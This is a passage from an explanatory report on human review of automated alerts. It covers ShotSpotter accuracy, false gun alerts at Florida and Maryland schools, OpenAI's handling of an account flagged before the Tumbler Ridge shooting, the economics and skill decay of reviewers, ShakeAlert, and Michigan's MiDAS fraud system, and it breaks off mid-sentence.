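The auditors' figures alone are consistent with a precision anywhere from 13 percent, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95 percent, if all of them were real. The upper figure would mean that officers found evidence after only about one in seven real shootings.

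Estimates of how many shootings go unreported help to narrow the range. According to a 2018 police report that SoundThinking cites, 75 to 80 percent of shooting incidents in New York are not reported to 911. If so, 20 to 25 percent of the real alerts should have a matching call. In June 2023, 89 alerts had one, which implies 356 to 445 real shootings, or 38 to 47 percent of all the alerts. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) cites a higher Brookings Institution estimate, that 88 percent go unreported, which would make about 79 percent of the alerts real. But that estimate came from ShotSpotter data, and any false alarms in the data would count as unreported shootings and push it up.

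These rough calculations assume that the police confirmed every alert with a matching call, and that people report all real shootings about equally often. But they suggest that the true figure is well above the auditors' 13 percent and well below the 97 percent accuracy that the company advertises.

That 97 percent depends on customers reporting errors. Edgeworth, a consulting firm SoundThinking commissioned to check its records, calculated an accuracy of 97.63 percent for 2022 and found that customers had identified only 0.36 percent of the 270,367 published alerts as false. But an officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether anyone fired a shot there, and so has no error to report. In New York, police labelled 5 percent of the June 2023 alerts unfounded, about 14 times the rate of false alerts that customers overall had reported in 2022.

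Edgeworth tested whether customers who rarely report errors had inflated the accuracy figure. Excluding them, or assuming that they reported more errors, changed the figure by less than one percentage point. A few such customers therefore did not distort the figure, but it could still be far too high if nearly all customers report only a fraction of the errors.

New York's contract uses yet another measure, which SoundThinking's letter calls a "90% accuracy rate":

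score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

Under this formula, every false alarm that passes review raises the score. In February 2022, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five others, for a score of 78 percent. If its reviewers had also published 165 alerts for firecrackers, the score would have been 90 percent. A company paid by this formula has a reason to prefer lenient reviewers, though the formula also penalises missed shootings, which the police mainly wanted to avoid.

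The audit also gives a rare public count of real shootings that ShotSpotter's microphones picked up but its software or a reviewer dismissed. In Manhattan in 2022, the company published 1,518 alerts, and the police told it about 57 such dismissed shootings. If officers confirmed 8 to 20 percent of the published alerts, as they did citywide in the sampled months, they confirmed about 120 to 300 shootings, and the 57 would be between a sixth and a third of all the known shootings that the microphones picked up. Manhattan was the system's weakest borough, and the figure doesn't separate the reviewers' mistakes from the software's. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that reviewers rarely dismiss a real shooting.

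ShotSpotter can be useful even with many false alarms. In June 2023, nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, and officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 98 seconds faster on average than outdoor shootings that callers reported. The police argue that the time saved is larger than this, because callers may wait minutes before calling.

### The clarinet

Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that a student flagged by ZeroEyes' software in December 2025 was carrying a clarinet. The alert, at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, passed the company's human review. The school went into a "code red" lockdown and the police responded.

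The principal told parents that there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". This suggests the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle, which would make it a look-alike.

The analyst may have confirmed the alert without being fully convinced there was a rifle. Under the threshold rule described earlier, if missing a rifle is a thousand times as bad as a needless lockdown, an analyst who sees even a 1 percent chance of a rifle should confirm the alert. The incident could be a mistake or a reasonable decision that turned out badly. A school might weigh the two errors differently from its vendor, since its students go through the lockdown.

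Someone at the school might have recognised the instrument at once. But ZeroEyes calls 911 and notifies on-site staff at the same time, so the people who know the school best learn of an alert when the response has already begun. A quick call to the front office first might have prevented the lockdown, but this step would somewhat delay the response to every real shooting.

One false alarm is little evidence of how good ZeroEyes' reviewers are, since even an analyst who cancels 99 percent of false alarms will eventually confirm one. Calculating their rejection rate would require the number of false alarms that reached the analysts and the number they let through, and the company has released little data of this kind. It reports about 4,000 alerts sent to clients in 2026 and more than 160 apprehensions, but these figures have the same weakness as New York's confirmed shootings. They don't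 show how many alerts were false, because an alert that led to no arrest might have been for a clarinet, a toy gun or a real gun whose owner had left.

Jacobs reports that the school district pays $250,000 for the service and that the district declined to say whether the service had ever stopped a real threat. The district gives deterrence as the main benefit, but deterrence would be hard to measure even with full records.

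### Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a 16-year-old student who was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three reviewers look at the alert and cancel it |
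| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers were the district's head of school safety, one of its safety managers and a school-safety coordinator from the county police. They reached the right decision within two minutes, but the police still arrived 17 minutes after the reviewers cancelled the alert.

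The response went ahead because the alert had also gone to people who weren't supposed to review it. According to The Banner, the state's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The district says that its other staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness". The principal opened the alert from a text message on a phone, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The inspector general's office noted that someone doing this could easily miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

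The inspector general also raised the concern that the school system can no longer control who receives what information once the police are involved, according to the local outlet WMAR. The precinct got its information by telephone from the school's officer, who had heard it from the principal. Three people had rejected the alert, but by the time officers set out, it had become a report of a person with a weapon.

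In November 2026, a lawsuit over the incident named the school system, the school board, the police department, the principal, a school safety officer and Omnilert as defendants. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran at four Black students. The officers allegedly forced the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert." The complaint also alleges that the officers had not seen the cancellation. These are one side's claims, though the student holding the bag had earlier given WMAR a similar account of drawn guns and handcuffs.

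The student's grandfather believes the software singled out the student because he is Black. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and said the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, with an unidentified item extending slightly past his fingers. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and no one can answer that by examining the software.

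The formulas for two checks in a row assume that a cancelled alert ends there. At Kenwood it could still lead to a response if any one of the other recipients acted on it. If the reviewers cancel a share *r* of false alarms, and each of *n* other people acts on a share *p* of the cancelled ones, then

share of false alarms that lead to no response = *r*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the hypothetical district with 1,000 false alarms a month, reviewers who cancel 95 percent let 50 through. If a dozen other people also receive the alerts, and each acts on one in 1,000 of the cancelled ones, they add about 11 police visits a month. Better review could not prevent these extra visits, because the reviewers had already cancelled those alerts, but sending alerts to fewer people would.

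Sending alerts to more people may also help, because a principal who recognises a real gun can object to a wrong cancellation. Baltimore County's new instructions keep some of this benefit by requiring administrators with concerns to directly contact the head of school safety or the head of schools, either of whom should know about the cancellation. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, moving everyone from text messages to Omnilert's app, and training school leaders and police twice a year. District officials said principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but investigators couldn't verify this because they received no attendance records.

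### An account flagged before a shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

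In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI confirmed that its automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it. They had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules but did not refer her, saying that it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. Closing the account did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she opened a second one, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

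In its first public statement, OpenAI told a CityNews radio station why it kept a high threshold for reporting users to police. It said that police arriving unannounced at a user's home can cause distress, and that reporting users also raises privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

Accounts differ on whether the reviewers themselves judged the danger too low. According to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated the case and that reviewers had urged executives to warn the Canadian police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes lawsuits filed in September 2026, which allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral, that company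 leaders vetoed it, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. British Columbia has also sued the company for not alerting the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

If reviewers misjudged the conversations, better training or a lower threshold might help. If they recognised the danger and managers overruled them, the review worked and the failure came afterwards. The failure at Kenwood also came after the review, but with the opposite result. Outsiders can't use the conversations to tell which happened, because OpenAI had not shared them with the public or the Canadian government when it wrote to the minister.

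OpenAI has since said that it would refer the same account today because of an "enhanced law enforcement referral protocol", according to the letter quoted by The Logic. The new criteria are more flexible about referring users who don't mention a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural specialists now help with difficult cases. OpenAI said it had improved the criteria "several months ago", according to Global News, so the change may have come before the shooting. Lowering the threshold doesn't change earlier decisions unless someone reviews them again. OpenAI was later asked to recheck its old cases, as CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports.

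The June 2025 decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose one in 1,000 accounts that reach the reviewers belongs to a future attacker, and the conversations don't show which one. Referring them all would send the police to 999 other people for each attacker. Some of those people may need help, and others may be writing fiction. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that a stricter reporting system would inevitably flag some people wrongly. He recalled that automatic reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed a child in the bath.

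But the reviewers did have access to the conversations, and if the newspaper's account is right, some of them thought this user stood out. It is also unknown whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, since that would have depended on what the police found and what they could legally do eight months before the attack.

OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so the number doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many dangerous users its reviewers decided not to refer.

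### Missing figures

An organisation needs four counts to measure how well a review stage works: real alerts confirmed, real alerts cancelled, false alarms confirmed and false alarms cancelled. Responses to confirmed alerts help show which were real, since someone usually goes to look. Hardly anyone investigates a cancelled alert, so the organisation learns of a wrong cancellation only if the event becomes known in some other way. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias.

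Rechecking cancelled alerts would be a slow way to find these errors. In the hypothetical district, a reviewer who confirms 95 percent of real alerts wrongly cancels about one real alert every two months, and someone would have to recheck about 2,000 cancelled alerts to find it.

The figures that the organisations in these cases have released don't fill the gap:

| System | Public figures | What the figures leave out |
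|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter | Reviewers agreed with the software over 90% of the time; customers identified 0.36% of published alerts as false | How many false alarms reviewers cancelled, and how many real shots they dismissed |
| ZeroEyes | About 4,000 alerts sent to clients in 2026 | How many alerts analysts cancelled, and how many of the 4,000 involved no gun |
| Baltimore County | Thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% needing police | How many cancelled alerts were real, and how many led to a response anyway |
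| OpenAI | More than 200 police referrals in three months | How many accounts staff reviewed, and how many referrals were justified |

An independent test could avoid the problem by using events whose causes the testers know. For ShotSpotter, they could fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times, then compare the software's classifications with the reviewers'. They could also play the same recordings to several reviewers, and to the same reviewer twice, to see how consistent the decisions are. Max argues that forensic methods normally undergo such tests and that ShotSpotter has not. Edgeworth's audit checked customer complaints, and Maryland's inspector general investigated a single incident.

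Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, said in the Associated Press report that he didn't know whether ShotSpotter with a reviewer would outperform the software alone, and that the company should run tests to find out. In a 2022 study he worked on, every human listener was worse than a voice-recognition system at identifying voices. That is a reason to doubt that reviewers help, but recognising a voice is a different task from recognising a gunshot, so the study doesn't show whether they improve ShotSpotter's results.

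New York's auditors recommended that the police publish the number of alerts, the share confirmed as shootings, the shootings the system missed or wrongly dismissed, and the time officers spend on unconfirmed alerts. The police neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, but warned that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it. In its letter, SoundThinking criticized most of the audit but supported its call for better record-keeping and more openness.

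## Why does the pressure to cut review grow as the machine improves?

Reviewing an alert costs about the same whether it is real or false. As a machine improves and more of its alerts are real, an organisation has to pay for more reviews to catch each false alarm. Reviewers also delay real alerts and wrongly cancel some of them, and this harm grows as more of the alerts are real. Some organisations will therefore be right to cut review.

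### What review costs

Gun-detection vendors charge by the camera. According to Igbonoba, VOLT AI's price for the school district in Robinson, Texas, was $385 a year per camera stream in 2025, and Omnilert's was $500, with discounts for larger orders. ZeroEyes says most of its customers pay less than $50 a month per camera. Its price for a single camera on a one-year contract is $230 a month. None of these figures shows how much of the price pays for the reviewers.

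Wages give a rough idea of what human review costs. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. Robinson's safety director mentioned $30,000 a year as the pay of someone who watches a camera. At that wage, staffing one screen costs $126,000 a year. A vendor would need the full Omnilert fee from about 250 cameras to cover that, even if the software cost nothing to run. Omnilert also advertises three monitoring sites in the United States, with backup power and networks, which add to the cost. Few school districts could justify this expense for themselves, but a vendor can spread it over many customers.

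### The cost of each false alarm caught

Let *c* be the cost of one review, *P* the precision of the alerts and *r* the reviewer's rejection rate. Then

cost per false alarm caught = *c* / ((1 − *P*)*r*)

The table is based on an invented cost of $5 per review and a reviewer who correctly identifies 95 percent of real alerts and 95 percent of false ones.

| Precision | False alarms caught, per 1,000 alerts | Real alerts wrongly cancelled, per 1,000 alerts | Review cost per false alarm caught |
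|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 940.5 | 0.5 | $5 |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | $11 |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | $53 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | $526 |

The last column rises slowly at first and then steeply. Improving precision from 1 to 50 percent only doubles the amount of review needed to catch each error, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten.

The table probably understates the rise because it holds the rejection rate at 95 percent, although reviewers tend to miss more false alarms when false alarms are rare. If the reviewer caught only 70 percent of them at 99 percent precision, each catch would cost $714. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on managing AI output where errors are costly, similarly argues that highly accurate output can become more expensive to verify as its errors become rarer.

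### When removing review is the right decision

Whether $526 is too much depends on what a false response costs. Let *h* be the harm from one false response, *m* the harm from one wrongly cancelled real alert, and *s* the share of real alerts that the reviewer confirms. Review is worth having if

(1 − *P*)*rh* > *c* + *P*(1 − *s*)*m*

The left side is the harm that an average review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the harm from real alerts that the reviewer wrongly cancels.

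At 99 percent precision, the reviewer in the table wrongly cancels about 50 real alerts for every 9.5 false ones caught. Even if the reviewer worked for free, review would be worthwhile only if a false response did more than five times as much harm as a wrongly cancelled real alert. That might be the case when the response is to shut down a hospital's computers over a minor intrusion, but hardly when the alert is for a gun or a cardiac arrest, so in those cases the organisation should remove this reviewer.

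If missing a real event is bad enough, the same reviewer can do more harm than good even at much lower precision. Suppose missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as sending the police for nothing. At 2 percent precision, the reviewer prevents 931 false responses per 1,000 alerts but cancels one real alert, so the harm slightly exceeds the benefit.

Changing the reviewer's threshold is a better response to that result than sending the police to every alert. Under Meyer and Kuchar's rule, an equally skilled reviewer should confirm about 99.5 percent of real alerts and cancel only 77 percent of false ones. This still prevents about 750 false responses per 1,000 alerts, and it wrongly cancels only about one real alert per 10,000 total alerts. The formula also leaves out that police would probably start responding more slowly if they had to answer all 980 false alarms.

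A more lenient threshold helps at 99 percent precision too. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer should cancel an alert only when it is very clearly false. Per 1,000 alerts, a reviewer who does this would catch about six false alarms and wrongly cancel about one real alert. The reviews cost $5,000 and avoid a net five or so errors, at roughly $1,000 each. Organisations could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth paying. But a reviewer who learned the job when most alerts were false may adjust too little and keep cancelling too many real ones.

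### Delay

Delay adds another term to the right side of the formula. It does harm only when the alert is real, because a false alarm can reach the police late without consequence. Suppose each review takes a minute. For every false alarm the reviewer catches, the real alerts that pass review are delayed by a total of 0.6 seconds at 1 percent precision, nine minutes at 90 percent, and 99 minutes at 99 percent.

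How much a delay matters varies enormously. A bank can often hold a payment for an hour without much harm. In the Nashville shooting, the gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even the three to five seconds that ZeroEyes claims for its fastest checks would be a noticeable part of the attack. Police could not have arrived within 17 seconds, but an alarm that locks doors might have helped.

Earthquake warnings must go out within seconds, which leaves no time for human review. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington. *Revised Technical Implementation Plan for the ShakeAlert System* (Given, Allen and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. Sensors near the start of an earthquake pick up the first shaking, and software estimates its location and size and how strongly the ground will shake elsewhere. If the estimate meets preset criteria,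 the system sends out an alert, which may reach people before the strong shaking does. Trains can then brake, fire stations can open their doors before they jam, and people can get under a table.

Given and colleagues write that an alert is not active long enough for a human reviewer to cancel it. In Route Fifty's *The Limits of Earthquake Early-Warning Alerts* (2018), the USGS seismologist Elizabeth Cochran says that if the system waits until it expects very strong shaking in San Francisco, the city can get only eight seconds of warning. A five-second review would use more than half of that, and a one-minute review would end after the strong shaking arrived.

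ShakeAlert relies on other protections instead. The software checks whether a signal is random noise or comes from a large, distant earthquake. The 2018 plan set a higher threshold for alerts to the public (magnitude 5.0) than for alerts to institutions such as railways (3.5), because a lower threshold produces more false alerts. Before installing new software, staff test it on about 120 sets of old recordings, including signals it could misclassify. A person can still investigate after an alert and retract it. Given and colleagues cite research suggesting that the public accepts false alerts if somebody explains them.

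These protections failed on December 4, 2025, when ShakeAlert sent a warning about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five sensors. Faulty communications corrupted the readings from three, the fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise. Phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, showed instructions to drop, cover and hold on, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. A USGS geophysicist said that, to his knowledge, the agency had never had a false alert like it.

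The USGS is changing the software to prevent a repeat but keeping the requirement for very fast alerts. That seems right, because most people who receive a false earthquake alert lose a minute and get a fright, while a late warning of a real earthquake is nearly useless. A false gun alert, however, can end with officers pointing weapons at a student, and a real one keeps most of its value if someone takes a few seconds to check it.

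### A better machine can also make review cheaper

The cost of catching each false alarm can rise while the total cost of review falls. In the invented school district, the software raised about 1,000 false alarms and nine real alerts a month, so reviewing them at $5 each would cost about $5,000. Suppose better software flags the same nine guns with only one false alarm. Precision rises to 90 percent and catching each false alarm now costs about $50 instead of $5, but the monthly bill drops to $50. A district that pays per review would save 99 percent without removing any reviewers.

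The saving depends on paying per review. If the district employs its own round-the-clock reviewers for $126,000 a year, they cost the same whether they see 1,009 alerts a month or ten. The cost of each false alarm they catch rises from about $11, when they catch about 11,400 a year, to about $11,000 with the better software, when they catch about 11. A manager who sees people waiting three days between alerts will want to give them something else to do. Sharing reviewers with other districts would save most of the money. Giving them other duties also saves money, but it recreates the conditions in which Parasuraman's volunteers stopped noticing the machine's failures.

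A machine can also create more review work as it improves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI that flags mistakes in food-aid payments in the United States. In one set of simulations, 80 percent of flags are correct no matter how many errors the AI detects. If the AI detects all the errors it is able to find instead of 60 percent of them, the number of flags rises by two-thirds, and so does the number of false flags that staff have to review.

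An organisation may also use the machine more widely because it works well. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, and so makes 50 percent more harmful approvals. Likewise, a school district whose new software halved the false alarms per camera, but ran on three times as many cameras, would have 50 percent more false alarms to review.

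Some monitoring companies use a second machine to screen alarms before a person reviews them. At the Australian firm JD Security, operators check video when a camera or sensor triggers an alarm. If a camera triggers more than ten times a month, the firm adds AI that checks for people and vehicles, at $16 per camera a month. At $5 a review, the AI would pay for itself by removing four reviews a month. But it presumably removes the easiest false alarms, leaving the reviewer with a larger share of false alarms that resemble real ones. If it wrongly removes a real alarm, no operator sees it.

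### Who pays and who is harmed

The break-even formula treats all the costs and harms as if one organisation bore them. In a school, the vendor or the district pays for review, the police pay for the visit, and the students go through the lockdown.

Suppose a false response does $500 of harm in total, and the reviewer never cancels a real alert. At 1 percent precision, an organisation has to bear just over 1 percent of that harm for review to save it money. At 90 percent precision, it has to bear about 11 percent. An organisation that bears 5 percent, or $25, would keep the reviewer at 1 percent precision and drop them at 90 percent, even though each $53 spent on review would still prevent $500 of harm, mostly to other people. At 99 percent precision, review costs more than it saves even if the organisation bears all the harm.

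The pressure also depends on how much of the harm from misses an organisation bears. A vendor that risks a lawsuit over a missed gun but pays nothing for police visits has a reason to keep reviewers who confirm anything doubtful. A police department that counts wasted visits but never hears about wrongly cancelled alerts may prefer reviewers who cancel too many.

Gun-detection contracts differ in who pays for review and who bears the harm from false alarms. ZeroEyes' *Pricing* lists round-the-clock human verification as part of its service. Customers pay by the camera, so the vendor keeps the savings if its reviewers spend less time on each alert. Most of the harm from the extra false alarms falls on the school and the police, though the vendor may also lose business if a school doesn't renew its contract after a needless lockdown.

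According to Omnilert's *Professional Monitoring*, customers can choose Omnilert's monitoring staff, their own security centre, their internal teams, a third party or a combination to do the review. The company says most customers welcome its monitoring.

A school that reviews its own alerts has a stronger reason than a vendor to review them carefully, because it bears more of the harm from a bad decision. But the review may look free, because the school already pays the staff who do it and nobody counts the time it takes from their other work. Those staff may also be off duty at night.

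Omnilert promises in *Verification & Escalation* that a person always verifies a detection. On the same page, it offers to deliver alerts "verified or unverified" to a customer's security centre. Sending them unverified is reasonable if the centre's staff check each one, but the promise then depends on the customer, and a busy centre could pass alerts straight to the police.

### Keeping reviewers motivated

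Even an organisation that wants to keep review may find it harder to get careful work from its reviewers as the machine improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argue that more reliable AI can make it more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox", and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument.

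*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a formula that shows why. If the machine is wrong in a share ε of cases, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches a share *q*(*e*) of those errors, then

final accuracy = 1 − ε(1 − *q*(*e*))

Suppose careful checking takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 95 percent of errors, while careless checking catches none. The employer can't see how carefully the reviewer checks, so it pays a bonus for each correct final decision. If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, careful checking raises accuracy from 90 to 99.5 percent, and the bonus must be at least $10.53 to make the effort worthwhile. If the machine is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, careful checking raises accuracy only from 99.9 to 99.995 percent. The bonus must then be about $1,050, and the employer would owe it on almost every decision, even to reviewers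 who never looked. As the machine's error rate approaches zero, the cost of motivating any effort this way grows without limit.

No real employer would pay such bonuses. The practical lesson is that managers can't keep reviewers careful by rewarding overall accuracy, because careless reviewers score almost as well as careful ones. The formula also doesn't account for the many reviewers who take care without a bonus, out of professional pride or concern for the people affected. The paper then looks for payment schemes that avoid the problem.

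*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites two related models. Guan and colleagues modelled how people respond to a machine and found that the most accurate machine may not produce the best results overall. Lu and Tomlin's model shows that managers may put less effort into their own forecasts once they have a prediction machine.

Organisations may also plan from the start to reduce review. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners in several industries. Nearly all said that people currently review the AI's output, but many expected a shift towards supervising the system as a whole. One, from the energy industry, said that as confidence grows, companies can "incrementally release the human". But an organisation may gain that confidence by watching the machine and reviewer succeed together. Their joint record doesn't show how well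 the machine would do alone unless someone counts the errors that the reviewer caught.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI can deliver the promised automation only to the extent that people oversee it less. To find an error in an AI's analysis of a case, a reviewer may have to redo the analysis, which uses up the time saved. The paper considers review workable for narrow tools, and most alarm systems are narrow. Checking a ten-second clip takes far less time than watching every camera, so a school keeps nearly all the saved labour even if a person reviews every alert.

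### Skill that fades while the machine works

Reviewers can also lose the skill that justifies keeping them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising the work that AI now does for them, so better AI can weaken oversight. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how this could happen even in a well-run organisation.

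In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period unless they get practice or training, both of which cost money. The organisation knows this, bears all the harm from missed errors, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost.

The staff and the checker contribute separate evidence, so their contributions add up:

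*d*′² = 0.25 + staff skill + checker's contribution

The 0.25 represents what people can detect without special training. Staff wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, and the signal detection formula gives their detection rate from *d*′.

An extra unit of staff skill adds less to detection when the checker is better. For staff with a skill of 0.48, one more unit would raise detection from about 53 to 64 percent with the weakest checker in the model, which contributes 2.25. With the best checker, which contributes 16, it would raise detection only from 99.3 to about 99.5 percent. The training costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the best checker provides less of it and drops routine practice altogether. If the checker then fails, its contribution falls to zero, and the staff have little skill left.

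| Checker | Routine practice kept | Staff skill | Errors detected, checker working | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These outcomes are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the model's parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The table shows that a better checker can leave an organisation less prepared for a failure, but not how large the effect would be in a real organisation.

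Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, 8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent. But during failures it misses more, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. Whether the better average is worth the worse failures depends on whether errors arrive evenly over time, as they do in the model. In a security operations centre they might not, because an intruder who knew the detection software was down could choose that moment to attack.

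Protecting against this adds fairly little to costs in the model. If the organisation with the best checker has to keep enough skill to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails, its costs rise by about 15 percent but remain less than half those of an organisation with the weakest checker. The organisation with the best checker could also accept more false alarms during a failure. If its staff flagged 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, their initial detection rate would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

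Promising to retrain staff after a failure gives less protection. The recovery in the table is quick because training takes effect in the next period. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that training takes four periods to help and that staff lose 10 percent of their skill in each period. An organisation that must keep skill above a minimum throughout would then have to start with about 1.37 times that minimum.

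Several of the model's assumptions may make the problem look larger than it is. The model assumes that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time in the long run, which few alarm operators would tolerate. If failures were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to maintain skill, but it would need that skill less often. The model's rate of skill loss is also a guess, and the Polish colonoscopy study can't supply the true rate. To measure it, Gan and Gan propose giving teams an automated checker in random order and repeatedly testing their staff without the checker.

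Other assumptions may make the problem look too small. The organisation in the table bears all the harm from its errors, and with the middle checker it detects 50 percent of errors when the checker fails. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps so little skill that it detects 23 percent. In the model, everyone also notices the failure at once and starts retraining. If a checker kept reporting that all was well while missing errors, the recovery in the last column wouldn't begin until somebody noticed. And if people and the checker find the same cases difficult, their evidence overlaps, so adding up their contributions overstates how well they do together.

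How far the model applies also depends on the alarm. Nurses can still look at patients when a monitor fails, and bank analysts can still examine payments, so their unaided skill is a fallback. Gun-detection reviewers have nothing to review if the software stops working. They are more likely to need their skill if the software keeps running but starts flagging many more objects that merely look like guns, perhaps after an update.

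## Has human review been removed in practice?

Some organisations have removed human review altogether, including two government agencies that then issued automated accusations against tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Others have kept their reviewers but let them see only some of the alerts. A few have added review or brought it back.

In the best-documented removals of human review, in Michigan and Australia, a welfare agency cut its staff out of the process while introducing a new system, largely to save money. Many of the accusations that followed were wrong. The cost formula in the previous section suggests a different pattern, in which an organisation is most tempted to cut review once its machine is nearly always right.

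### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to investigate suspected benefit fraud. In October 2013, the agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the contract to build it was worth more than $47 million and that the agency laid off hundreds of fraud investigators at about the same time. The agency was short of money. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that the state's auditor had found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

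MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' and flagged discrepancies. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people stopped checking once their benefits ended, and allowed ten days for a reply. The state then sent a letter announcing a finding of fraud. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the state began taking money from wages and tax refunds. The bill was about five times the original benefits, because the state added a 400 percent fine plus interest. The agency later acknowledged that most cases went through all these steps without human review.

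The lawyers who sued the agency traced many errors to two rules. One spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks he said he was unemployed. Under the other rule, the agency accepted the employer's account whenever the employer and the worker disagreed about why a job had ended.

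An investigator could have called the employer and asked which weeks Grifka had worked. Claimants who tried to correct such mistakes themselves rarely succeeded. In one month of 2014, about 90 percent of the more than 260,000 calls to the agency's phone line during business hours went unanswered.

The agency escaped the harm from its false accusations and also profited from them, at least until the lawsuits. Penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

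The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. The following year, at the request of a Michigan congressman, it rechecked some of them. Associated Press (2017) reported that staff had re-examined 22,427 automatic findings and overturned 20,965, or 93 percent. That figure became the system's best-known error rate, but the agency then reviewed the rest, including cases that staff had worked on. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave partial results for those in May, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final ones in August:

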